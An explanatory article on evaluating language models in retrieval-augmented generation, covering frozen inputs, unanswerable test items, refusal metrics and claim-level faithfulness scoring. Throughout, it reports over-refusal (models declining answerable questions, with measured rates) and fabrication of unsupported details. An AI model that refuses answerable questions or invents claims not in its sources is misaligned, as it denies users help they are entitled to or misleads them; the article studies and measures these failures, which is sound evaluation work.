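# How language models differ when they answer from the same retrieved documents

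## What is compared when only the model changes

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. A RAG system first searches a collection of documents, then gives the model the results so that it can answer from them as well as from its training. The method suits questions whose answers are in documents that were not in the training text or have changed since, such as clinical guidelines, a firm's project plans, or a shop's terms of sale.

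*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a fairly typical system, an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on an Android device. Its collection holds 87 guideline documents, cut into 63,650 passages. Each passage has an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a nurse types a question, the retriever (the part that searches) computes the question's embedding and picks the three passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The software pastes those passages into the prompt next to the question, and the generator, a small language model, writes an answer with citations.

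Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, put the process into symbols. Slightly condensed, it comes to two lines:

*C* = *R*(*f*(*q*))

*y* = *G*(*τ*, *q*, *C*)

Here *q* is the user's question, *f* is a step that turns it into a search query, and *R* is the retriever. *C* is the set of passages that *R* returns, called the retrieved context once they are in the prompt. *τ* is the task instruction, the fixed text that tells the model what to do with the question and the passages. *G* is the model and *y* is its answer. *C* can mix passages that contain evidence with passages that only resemble the question, and it may contain no evidence at all. *G* must find the evidence, ignore the rest, and recognize when there is none.

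To compare two models, keep *τ*, *q* and *C* and change only *G*:

*y*₁ = *G*₁(*τ*, *q*, *C*) and *y*₂ = *G*₂(*τ*, *q*, *C*)

When models answer from the same passages, the search cannot be the reason their answers differ. Ren ran one such test on 2,989 questions, giving the same passages for each question to two models small enough to run on-device and one far larger model. The passages came from a set already graded for relevance, which also kept a poor search from making the answers worse.

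"The same passages" must mean the same text in the same order. If one model accepts only short prompts and the software cuts off the last passage, *C* has changed. *G* includes the way the model chooses words as well as the numbers it learned in training. Models usually choose words partly at random, so one model can give two different answers to the same prompt, and a difference between single replies from two models may be noise. With a commercial model, *G* also includes any hidden instructions and filters the provider adds.

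Some systems cannot keep the evidence the same when the model changes. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit AI*, tested an office assistant in three set-ups. In the document set-up, a similarity search picks two passages without the model's involvement, so two models can receive identical evidence. In the agent set-up, the model decides whether to look in the documents, the task list or the chat history. Two models may then collect different evidence, and their scores combine skill at searching with skill at answering. The plain set-up is a closed-book run, which supplies no documents and shows the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it knows from training.

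### Where the question came from

In a reading-comprehension test, a program has to answer a question using a given paragraph. In the first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, every paragraph contained the answer, so a program could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Unanswerable questions in earlier datasets were often easy to spot, so the crowdworkers who wrote the new ones had to keep them on the paragraph's topic and make sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, right after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. A program scores 1 if it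 declines to answer such a question and 0 if it gives any answer.

SQuAD supplies the paragraph that contains the answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) used a retriever to choose the text from Wikipedia, which they had split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. They named this method retrieval-augmented generation. They joined the passage to the question and gave both to a model called BART, which wrote the answer. They called BART's parameters, the numbers set by training, the parametric memory, and the searchable Wikipedia the non-parametric memory. They also compared their results with those of closed-book systems, which answer from parameters alone.

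Their design differed from the one-prompt form above. The model read each retrieved passage *z* separately, and in the simpler of two variants the system then weighted the results by how relevant the retriever had rated each passage to the question *x*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the top passages *z*

Lewis and colleagues also trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes the question, so replacing BART would have meant training both again. Changing only the model became a simple experiment once a general-purpose model could take all the passages in one prompt, with no special training.

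### Declining, and staying within the documents

Whether a model should answer depends first on what the context contains. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. The model may combine facts but may not invent the link between them. For example, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. The definition does not use the true answer, so a sufficient context can still be wrong.

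The most obvious defect is a context that doesn't contain the answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) lists five more: ambiguity, contradiction, a false premise (a question about a company's "Mars division" when it has none), the wrong level of detail (a question about a city's average income when the context gives only two salaries), and a request for an opinion when the context has only facts.

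A model may decline to answer for either of two largely unrelated reasons. Abstention is declining because the evidence is missing, unclear or contradictory. A safety refusal is declining because the model judges the request or the documents harmful or legally restricted, and it can happen even when the model is able to answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, as do Muhamed and colleagues, who call the two epistemic refusal and compliance refusal. The wording of a reply often doesn't show which one occurred, since "I can't help with that" fits both.

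Papers do not all use "abstention" in the same way, though. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any refusal to answer, including refusal on grounds of harm. Readers therefore have to check what a paper's "abstention rate" includes.

An over-refusal is declining a question that the model should have answered from the context, and a missed refusal is answering one that it should have declined. Muhamed and colleagues, who call the first a false refusal, compute its rate over only the answerable questions and the rate of missed refusals over only the unanswerable ones. A model that declines every question therefore has no missed refusals and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

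Researchers also define "over-refusal" differently. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, 2025) use it to mean declining a harmless question, regardless of what was retrieved. In one of their items, the question is about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain, and the retrieved text includes a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. They also instruct the model to use only the supplied contexts, so when those contexts are useless, an honest abstention could be counted together with safety refusals. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, 2025) count declining as over-refusal if the model could have answered from memory, even when every retrieved document is irrelevant.

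When a model does answer, the answer can be checked for faithfulness and for correctness. An answer is faithful if the retrieved context supports every claim in it, whether or not the context is true. It is correct if its claims match the facts, whatever their source. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between factuality with respect to the given context and factuality with respect to the world. Its test scores only faithfulness, and one unsupported claim fails the whole reply.

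Ren counts an answer as unfaithful if it contradicts the context or adds a clinical claim that the context does not support. Leaving something out or declining to answer does not count, because neither invents anything. A model that always declines is therefore perfectly faithful, so a faithfulness score means little without a refusal count. Fabrication is narrower than unfaithfulness and covers only specific answers that the context does not support and that the model made up, not true information it learned in training.

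### One question, four contexts

In an invented example, a chain of homeware shops called Brindle's has had a 30-day refund period for years, and so many web pages mention it that most models have probably learned it. A customer asks the chain's assistant, "How many days do I have to return a kettle for a refund?" The model has instructions to answer only from the supplied documents and to say so when they don't contain the answer.

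The first half of that is a grounding instruction. Jacovi and colleagues print several examples, such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context", and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the rule for the test's second version. The examples Jacovi and colleagues print do not include the second half, which explicitly permits the model to decline. Itai and colleagues include both halves.

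Suppose the retriever might return any of four contexts:

1. **States the answer.** "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days for a full refund."
2. **On the topic but silent.** "Refunds go to the original card. Customers may exchange unused goods within 60 days."
3. **Contradicts common knowledge.** "Customers may return unused goods within 3 days for a full refund." Someone has dropped a zero.
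4. **Two passages disagree.** One page gives 30 days for refunds and another gives 14. Neither has a date.

| Context | Possible reply | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "30 days." | Faithful, correct |
| 1 | "30 days, in the original box." | Unfaithful: the box is a fabrication. The 30 days is supported and correct |
| 1 | "The documents do not settle this." | Abstention, and an over-refusal |
| 1 | "I cannot give legal advice on consumer rights." | Safety refusal, and an over-refusal |
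| 2 | "The documents do not give a refund period." | Abstention, rightly; faithful |
| 2 | "30 days." | Missed refusal; unfaithful but correct, from parametric knowledge |
| 2 | "60 days." | Missed refusal; unfaithful, incorrect (a misreading of the exchange rule) |
| 2 | "45 days." | Missed refusal; unfaithful, incorrect, a fabrication |
| 2 | "They do not give a period, but it is probably 30 days." | Partial abstention; the guess is correct but unsupported |
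| 3 | "3 days." | Faithful, incorrect |
| 3 | "30 days." | Unfaithful, correct |
| 3 | "The document gives 3 days, but Brindle's normally allows 30." | The 3 days is supported; the 30 is correct but unsupported, so unfaithful on a strict count |
| 3 | "I cannot tell." | Abstention, and an over-refusal |
| 4 | "One page gives 30 days and another 14, so I cannot settle it." | Abstention, rightly; faithful |
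| 4 | "30 days." | Missed refusal; correct, but one passage supports it and the other contradicts it |
| 4 | "14 days." | Missed refusal; incorrect, with the same split support |
| 4 | "30 days, or 14 for sale items." | Missed refusal; unfaithful, the sale rule is a fabrication |

A person can label seventeen replies by hand, but for thousands, evaluators use a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that scores another model's answers. Jacovi and colleagues use three judge models at once to reduce the effect of any one judge's preference for its own output.

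The plain "30 days" in context 1 gets full marks whether the model read the figure or remembered it. Context 3 distinguishes the two, because reading gives 3 and memory gives 30. A closed-book run also helps, because a model that answers "30 days" with no documents could have done so from memory in context 1. Itai and colleagues invent the companies, products and people in their questions, so models cannot answer from memory.

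Context 2 is a shop example of the trap used in SQuAD 2.0, where the text contains a number of the right type that does not answer the question. The reply "30 days" is hard to score because it gives the customer the right figure, but the model was instructed not to supply it. By Zhou and colleagues' standard, a model that knows the figure should give it, and careful abstention counts as over-refusal. Either standard is defensible, but refusal rates measured under the two should not be reported in the same column.

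Wen and colleagues call the hedged guess in context 2 partial abstention. How it is scored depends on the judge's instructions. The instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count "I don't know," "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, but not a direct answer without sufficient caveats. "Probably 30 days" is a borderline case under these instructions.

Contexts 3 and 4 are both knowledge conflicts, a term that covers both a context that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge and documents that contradict one another. Context 3 is wrong but still sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so "I cannot tell" is an over-refusal. Researchers disagree about whether a model should ever prefer its own knowledge to the document. According to *When Context Misleads* (2026), the right reply depends on what the user asked for: "3 days" if the user wants the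 context followed strictly, or "30 days" if the user wants the truth.

In context 4, the answer "30 days" meets one requirement of faithfulness but not the other. A judge who looks for support will pass it because one page contains it, while a judge who looks for contradiction will fail it because the other page gives 14. If the 14-day page were headed "Terms until 2019" and the other "Current terms", the context would be sufficient, "30 days" would be faithful and correct, and abstaining, which was right without these headings, would be an over-refusal.

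## Building the test set and counting refusals

The replies about the kettle are easy to label because each invented context is a line or two long, and a reader can see at once whether it gives a refund period. Comparing real models takes a few hundred items like these, each with a question, its passages and a right response that the evaluator knows in advance.

### Freezing the inputs

Running the retriever once for each question and saving the results lets every model read the same passages in the same order. If the retriever ran again for each model, the evidence could change during the comparison because someone had updated a document or rebuilt the index.

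The prompt, including any date in it, also needs to stay the same for every model. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) uses generated questions with phrases such as "roughly 9 months ago", so its prompt gives a fixed current date, 29 September 2025. If the prompt had used the real date, a model tested a few months later would have been answering a different question.

Decoding settings, mainly temperature, control how a model picks its next word. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable word, and at higher values it picks less probable words more often. Itai and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model that supported it. Some models don't, so evaluators can't always use identical settings, but they can record the ones they used.

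A temperature of 0 does not make a test perfectly repeatable. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran Qwen3 235B at temperature 0 on two servers with the same type of chip. On questions about things absent from the documents, the model fabricated answers 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on the other. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.4% of the time on AMD chips and 6.4% on Nvidia chips. Roig suspects that the two platforms had different versions of the software that runs the model. If the two DeepSeek results had been labeled as different models, an evaluator would have concluded that one was clearly better, so the software version should be recorded too.

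The limit on reply length also has to be the same for every model. Models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the limit, and the cut-off reply is neither an answer nor a refusal. Roig counts these replies separately.

### Obtaining items with a known right response

The easiest way to make an unanswerable item is to take an answerable one and delete the passages that contain the answer. Itai and colleagues did this with 54 questions. Each came with at least eight passages, some with evidence and some that only shared the question's topic or keywords. Removing the evidence produced 54 more items on which the model should abstain. Because every question appeared in both forms, its wording gave no clue about whether to answer.

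Deleting the passages marked as holding the answer doesn't make a question unanswerable if the collection contains the same fact elsewhere. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports how often answers remained after deletion in two sets of questions. In the smaller set, 748 questions had a passage with the answer among the top 20 search results. Deleting the marked passages left only 257 of them with no answer in the top 50. In the larger set, 783 of 1,634 questions passed the same check. Without this check, more than half of the "unanswerable" questions would still have had an answer in the top 50 results, and a model that found it would have been wrongly counted as failing to refuse.

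Searching the documents for the answer's exact words is a rough check, because it misses paraphrases and counts a match when a name appears in an unrelated sentence. Joren and colleagues compared several checks with human labels on 115 deliberately difficult items. Searching for the true answer matched the human labels on 80.9% of items. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example but not the true answer, matched them on 93.0%. That still leaves about 7 labels in 100 wrong, so someone should read a sample.

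Deletion also creates only one kind of defect, missing information. To get the others, Muhamed and colleagues edited answerable items. They wrote 176 editing instructions covering their six kinds of defect at three strengths. The model should still answer after a low-strength edit, which leaves the item answerable, but should abstain after a medium- or high-strength edit. In the shop example, a low-strength contradiction might be two pages with different refund periods, one of them headed "Terms until 2019". Removing that heading would make the contradiction medium-strength.

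The single-document benchmark started from 100 questions that all of the leading models tested had answered correctly, so a failure on the edited version is probably due to the edit. Four language models wrote the edits, and each edit had to pass checks by all four. Requiring all four was justified because the models passed, on average, 91.0% of their own edits but 82.1% of one another's. A human expert then reviewed 180 of the surviving items and passed 93.1%, or 88.3% in the benchmark with several documents per question.

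Edited items have two drawbacks. Real documents are often flawed in messier ways than an editing instruction can specify. Even the answerable items are lightly damaged, so a model's over-refusal rate on them will probably be higher than on ordinary questions.

A variant of this method leaves the documents alone and writes new questions. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a program for this called UAEval4RAG, which works on any collection. It produces six kinds of request:

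- underspecified ("Is a pet allowed?", with no place named)
- based on a false assumption
- nonsensical
- in need of a format the system can't handle, such as a photo
- unsafe
- out-of-database, meaning on the collection's topic but with no answer in it

For the first five categories, a language model reads a random passage, writes a request of the chosen kind and explains why it fits, and a second prompt checks the result. For out-of-database requests, the program extracts key phrases from the collection and fetches recent news articles about them. It writes a question from an article, searches the collection with that question, and has a language model confirm that none of the passages found contains an answer. Three authors reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two collections and judged that 92% fitted their category.

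The unsafe requests have to be on the collection's topic. Peng and colleagues point out that a Disney chatbot asked how to commit a financial crime will probably decline because it has no documents on the subject, so the refusal is not evidence about its safety training. The correct response to unsafe requests is a safety refusal, not an abstention, so their results belong in a separate column.

News-based questions can also fail because the model may have learned the news in training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, used UAEval4RAG to make out-of-database questions, whose answers the collection was not supposed to contain. Three leading models still answered between 26% and 39% of them correctly. Liu and colleagues then wrote harder questions, each combining facts from two to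 six passages, at least one of which came from a recent article outside the collection. The models answered between 12% and 19% of these correctly.

Itai and colleagues avoided most of this problem by inventing the subject matter. Three native Japanese speakers wrote the documents with some help from a language model, and two of the three independently reviewed every item. Making items this way is slow, and the whole test has 114 questions. A model can also still use general knowledge to guess an answer, such as 11 a.m. for the check-out time of an invented hotel.

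Roig's method, RIKER, automatically fills a database with made-up facts and then uses templates to turn the entries into documents. No language model writes any of the text. The unanswerable questions ask about an entity that appears in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. Because the database holds every right answer, a program can score the replies without a judge model, and a new random seed produces a fresh test that no model can have seen. The documents are less realistic, however, because text from templates is more regular than contracts or e-mails written by many people.

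A firm choosing a model for its own documents should probably start with deletion and check carefully what is left, because this keeps the text its users will ask about. Generated documents are better for measuring fabrication, since a specific answer about an entity that appears nowhere must be made up.

### Controls

A closed-book run shows how much of a score could have come from memory. Do and colleagues asked eight models the same questions with and without documents. On questions that needed only one step of reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39.4% correctly without documents, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered 7.7%. With documents, they answered 83.5% and 73.5% correctly. Because GPT-5 could already answer many of the questions from memory, the scores with documents alone don't show how similar the two models are at reading them.

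An evaluator can drop the questions that a model answers correctly closed-book, or report them separately. A question dropped for one model has to be dropped for all of them, so that every model is scored on the same questions. This doesn't remove every lucky answer. Joren and colleagues found that the questions models answered correctly despite insufficient context included yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time, and questions with two candidates, such as which of two bands has more members. Questions that ask for a name, a date or an amount are harder to guess.

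Models tend to use evidence better in some parts of a long prompt than in others, so evaluators can shuffle the passages to check the effect of position, as Itai and colleagues did. To compare models, the evaluator should save each shuffle and give it to every model, then repeat the test with other saved shuffles. Shuffling can also cause refusals. When Itai and colleagues split large tables into pieces and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to extract the data and often abstained, although the evidence was all there. Pieces of one table should therefore stay together, unless the retriever in the real system also scatters them.

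Repeated runs show how much a model's results vary by chance. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. Eight runs may be too many for a small project, but one is not enough to measure this variation.

### Recognizing a refusal

Refusals are easiest to count when the model gives them as fixed codes. Muhamed and colleagues told each model either to answer or to give one of six codes, such as one for contradictory documents and another for a false premise. The code also shows whether the model identified the defect, and their "refusal accuracy" counts a refusal only if its code is correct. A model that always gave the code for missing information would therefore score badly. However, the list of codes alerts the model that there may be defects. Real users don't supply such a list, and without it the model may decline less often.

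One way to count refusals is to search each reply for phrases from a list, such as "I cannot answer". *REMem* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "no information available", the phrase the instructions prescribe, or if the system fails to produce an answer. Searching for phrases takes little compute, but it makes mistakes. It would probably miss the refusal "The policy is silent on this", and it might wrongly count "The documents do not cover sale items, but for a kettle you have 30 days" as a refusal. Counting empty replies as refusals also means that a system can get credit for declining to answer when it has actually crashed.

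A judge model can detect refusals that don't use a fixed phrase. The judge in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a statement that the model can't answer from the context or that its knowledge is limited. Under the second criterion, "They do not give a period, but it is probably 30 days" could count as a refusal even though it gives a figure.

How hedged replies like this one are counted can change a result substantially. Suppose a model is given 100 unanswerable items, declines 70, hedges on 20 and answers 10 outright. Its missed-refusal rate is 10% if hedges count as refusals and 30% if they count as answers. *MARO* (2026) avoids the choice by putting hedges in a separate category. Maskey and colleagues have their judge separate direct from indirect refusals, but then add the two together.

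Peng and colleagues give each reply two labels. One records whether the system answered, declined or asked for clarification. The other records whether the reply was acceptable, by a standard that depends on the kind of request. For instance, the system may ask for clarification when a request is underspecified, but when asked for a photo, it must explain that it can't supply one. Models can rank differently on the two labels. On requests written for one collection, Google's Gemini Pro declined more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o (59.8% vs. 55.2%), but slightly fewer of its replies were acceptable (51.0% vs. 52.5%). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined only a little more often than either (63.2%), but far more of its replies were acceptable (77.0%). Much of its lead came from requests for unsupported formats, where 88% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 32% of GPT-4o's.

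Judge models also make mistakes. Three authors labeled 150 replies by hand as acceptable or not, and three judge models agreed with their labels between 81% and 84% of the time. When two models' refusal rates differ by only a few points, an evaluator should read the replies before trusting the difference.

### The formulas

Let *A* be the number of answerable items and *U* the number of unanswerable ones. A model declines *a* of the answerable items and *u* of the unanswerable ones, and answers *k* of the answerable items correctly. Then:

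over-refusal rate = *a* / *A*

missed-refusal rate = (*U* − *u*) / *U*

refusal precision = *u* / (*a* + *u*)

refusal recall = *u* / *U*

refusal F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

accuracy among attempted answers = *k* / (*A* − *a* + *U* − *u*)

Precision is the share of the model's refusals that were correct. Recall is the share of unanswerable items that the model refused, so recall and the missed-refusal rate add up to 100%. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The last formula treats every answer to an unanswerable item as wrong. Joren and colleagues count such an answer as correct if it matches the true one, which gives the model credit for remembered answers and lucky guesses. Because these rules differ, a report has to state which one it follows.

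*REMem* reports refusal results for two systems, one with higher precision and the other with higher recall. Its own system, also called REMem, declined 344 questions with a precision of 73.3% and a recall of 56.8%. A rival, Graphiti, declined 954 with a precision of 38.9% and a recall of 83.6%. These figures imply that the test had about 444 unanswerable questions. Graphiti declined about 371 of them, but also about 583 questions that had answers. REMem declined about 252 of the unanswerable questions and only about 92 of the others. Ranking the systems by recall alone would put Graphiti first, although REMem had the higher F1, at 64% against 53%.

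A model that refuses almost every question, or almost none, can look even better on the wrong measure. The four models below are invented, and each is tested on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable items.

| Behavior | Over-refusal rate | Missed-refusal rate | Refusal precision | Refusal recall | Refusal F1 | Accuracy among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 67% | No attempts |
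| Answers only 5 easy items, all correctly | 95% | 0% | 51% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Answers everything, 85 correctly | 0% | 100% | No refusals | 0% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Declines 20 answerable and 80 unanswerable items; 72 correct answers | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 72% |

The second model is useless but has perfect accuracy among attempted answers. Many tests have only answerable items. On such a test the third model scores highest, because it gets 85 of the 100 right and the more careful fourth model gets 72. Do and colleagues found a real case of a misleading score. In their closed-book run, DeepSeek-R1 recognized 39.5% of the questions with a false premise, the most of any of the eight models, but it tended to call any question a false-premise question.

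Scoring programs can also reward refusals by accident. *Eywa* (2026) describes a scoring program for LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, that can give credit for declining when the retrieved context doesn't contain the exact text of the true answer. If the context states the answer in other words, the program rewards an over-refusal. *Eywa* defines a corrected score that is 0 for any refusal on an answerable question and otherwise measures how many words the reply shares with the true answer. This word-overlap measure is also called F1, but it is different from refusal F1.

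Even refusal F1 depends on the share of test questions that are unanswerable. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) used the test sets QAMPARI, in which 705 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable from the retrieved documents, and ASQA, in which 338 of 948 were. A model that declines every question would get a refusal F1 of 83% on QAMPARI and 53% on ASQA.

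Their own measure, TRUST-SCORE, makes this harder to exploit. It is the average of three parts:

TRUST-SCORE = (F1 for grounded refusals + F1 for answer correctness + F1 for citations) / 3

The first part, the grounded-refusal score, is the average of refusal F1 and answering F1. Answering F1 measures how well a model identifies the questions it should answer. On QAMPARI, a model that declines every question gets 83% for refusal F1 but 0 for answering F1, so its grounded-refusal score is 41%. A model that never declines gets a grounded-refusal score of 23%.

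The second part compares the answer with the claims that a full answer would contain, counting only those that the retrieved documents support. Suppose a full answer has four claims and the documents support two. Under an ordinary score, a model that adds the other two from memory gets 4 out of 4, while a model that keeps to the documents can get at most 2 out of 4. TRUST-SCORE gives both models 2 out of 2. It then averages these results once over the questions the model answered and once over the questions the model should have answered, and combines the two averages. Answering an unanswerable question lowers the first average, and declining an answerable one lowers the second.

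The third part of TRUST-SCORE measures citation quality, and it falls when the cited documents don't support a statement or the model adds unnecessary citations. A model that refuses every question gives no correct answers and no citations, so its TRUST-SCORE on QAMPARI would be about 14%.

In TRUST-SCORE, Song and colleagues treat a question as answerable if the documents support at least one of the expected claims. Under this rule, a model that finds one claim out of four and declines because the evidence is incomplete has over-refused. This choice is debatable, since some users would prefer the model's caution.

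Peng and colleagues use a simpler combined score, 0.7 × the share of correct answers to answerable questions + 0.3 × the share of acceptable replies to unanswerable ones. With one prompt, their system got 88.0% on the first share and 53.2% on the second. With another, it got 74.8% and 83.0%. The combined scores were nearly equal, at 77.6% and 77.3%, even though the two versions would feel very different to use. With equal weights, the second prompt would score 8 points higher. Peng and colleagues say that no weights suit every system, so a combined score should always appear next to its parts.

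### How certain the rates are

Itai and colleagues had 54 answerable questions. On the English version, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 20 of them and GPT-5 declined 5, which gives over-refusal rates of 37% and 9%. A different set of 54 questions would have given somewhat different rates. A 95% interval shows roughly how different. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. For small samples the Wilson interval works well:

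(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of items, *p* is the measured rate and *z* is 1.96. For 20 refusals out of 54, the result is 0.379 ± 0.125, or about 25% to 50%. For 5 out of 54, it is 0.120 ± 0.079, or about 4% to 20%. These intervals don't overlap, so Claude Sonnet 4 very probably was the more cautious model on questions of this kind. But the exact rates remain uncertain, and a model with 6 refusals could not be distinguished from one with 5. Measuring a rate of around 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 answerable items.

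Separate intervals also waste information, because they ignore the fact that both models were given the same questions. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a paired test removes this shared difficulty by using only the questions on which the two models behaved differently.

Suppose one model declines 12 of the 54 answerable questions and another declines 5. The intervals are about 13% to 35% and 4% to 20%, which overlap, so the totals alone don't settle whether the models differ. If the 5 questions are all among the 12, the models differ on 7 questions, and the first model declined all 7. If the two were equally cautious, each difference would be like a coin toss, and 7 tosses all land the same way only 1.6% of the time (2 × ½⁷). This is the exact form of McNemar's test, and here it gives fairly strong evidence of a real difference. If instead the 12 and the 5 had no question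 in common, the models would differ on 17 questions, split 12 to 5, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 14% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish results item by item.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent, and often they aren't. Eight runs of 54 questions produce 432 replies, but replies to the same question are related, so the evaluator should first combine the runs for each question. Muhamed and colleagues made the 1,600 items of their single-document benchmark from 100 original questions, and a model that misreads one passage may well fail on several of its edited versions. The evaluator should calculate the interval for such a test by resampling the 100 questions, keeping all versions of each question together, because treating the 1,600 items as independent would make the interval too narrow.

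## Checking whether answers stay within the documents

An evaluator has to check an answer one claim at a time to find claims that aren't in the documents, because refusal counts only show whether the model answered.

### From a reply to a score

Suppose Brindle's is a British chain, and a customer asks its assistant how to return a kettle. The retriever finds two passages:

- Passage 1: "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days for a full refund. No receipt is needed."
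- Passage 2: "Refunds go to the original card."

The model replies: "You can return an unused kettle within 30 days for a full refund. It goes back to your original card within five working days. You will need your receipt. By law, you can also return a faulty kettle for a refund within 30 days. Hope that helps!"

The evaluator, or a judge model, first splits the reply into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. The second sentence becomes two claims, because the documents may support the part about the card but not the part about the timing. "Hope that helps!" is left out because it makes no factual claim. In the rewritten claims, "the refund" replaces "It". Statements in an answer are often too short to check without this rewriting. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about penguins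 in which the single word "tallest" stands for the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world.

Next, the judge looks for text in the passages that would establish each claim. The judge can be a language model with instructions or a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. The judge should process all the passages together, since a claim may combine facts from two of them. Jacovi and colleagues point out that many specialized classifiers can process only short texts or can't do the reasoning that some claims need.

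The judge then labels each claim. "Contradicted" means the context rules the claim out, and "unsupported" means the context neither establishes it nor rules it out.

| Claim | Evidence in the context | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An unused kettle can go back within 30 days for a full refund | Passage 1 | Supported |
| The refund goes to the original card | Passage 2 | Supported |
| The refund takes five working days | None | Unsupported, a fabrication |
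| The customer needs a receipt | Passage 1 says the opposite | Contradicted |
| By law, a faulty kettle can go back within 30 days for a refund | None | Unsupported, but true in the UK |

The last step is to combine the labels into a score. Two of the five claims are supported, so the reply scores 40% by share of supported claims and fails under all-or-nothing scoring. If the model had left out the claims about the receipt and the five working days, the share would rise to two out of three, but the reply would still fail all-or-nothing scoring because of the sentence about the law. That sentence is true and would be useful to a customer with a faulty kettle, but it is unfaithful because the shop's documents don't contain it and nobody at the shop has checked it.

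The share of supported claims depends on how finely the judge splits a reply into claims. If it treats "unused", "within 30 days" and "full refund" as three claims, the same reply has four supported claims out of seven, or 57%. Every model's replies should therefore go through the same splitting procedure.

An all-or-nothing score is less sensitive to how replies are split into claims but very sensitive to their length. If each claim has probability *p* of being supported, independently of the others, a reply with *n* claims passes with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.98, a reply with 5 claims passes 90% of the time and a reply with 20 claims 67% of the time. A model that writes long replies can therefore look much less faithful than one that writes short replies, even if its individual claims are just as reliable, so the average reply length is worth reporting next to the score.

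Labels can also record what kind of error the model made. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model replies in which people marked the unfaithful passages, has four types:

- **Evident conflict:** the reply plainly contradicts the context, as with the receipt.
- **Subtle conflict:** the reply changes the meaning, often by swapping in a word of different strength. If the context says that staff *may* inspect returned goods, a reply that they *will* inspect them is a subtle conflict.
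- **Evident introduction of baseless information:** the reply adds a detail that the context doesn't contain, such as the five working days.
- **Subtle introduction of baseless information:** the reply adds an inference or a judgment, such as a remark that the shop makes returns easy.

None of the four types depends on whether an addition is true. To find out, an evaluator needs to check each unsupported claim against a source outside the context and give it a second label.

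### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding test uses all-or-nothing scoring. Its second version appeared in December 2025 as one of the four parts of *The FACTS Leaderboard*. It uses the same prompts as the first version, 860 public and 859 private. Each prompt contains a document, a request and an instruction to stay grounded in the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and can be as long as 32,000. Half of them are about medicine or law. The people hired to write the requests avoided any that needed mathematics or expert knowledge, so the test mostly measures how well models find, summarize and explain what a document contains. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle keeps the private prompts and runs the models.

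Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each read every reply. A judge passes a reply only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support (a greeting, for example, needs none). A model could do well on this rule by writing very little, so the same judges also check whether the reply addresses the request. For example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this reply, but it gives no reasons, so the judges disqualify it and it counts as inaccurate. A bare refusal would presumably fail too, since the writers composed only requests that the document could satisfy. The final score is the average of the two judges' percentages.

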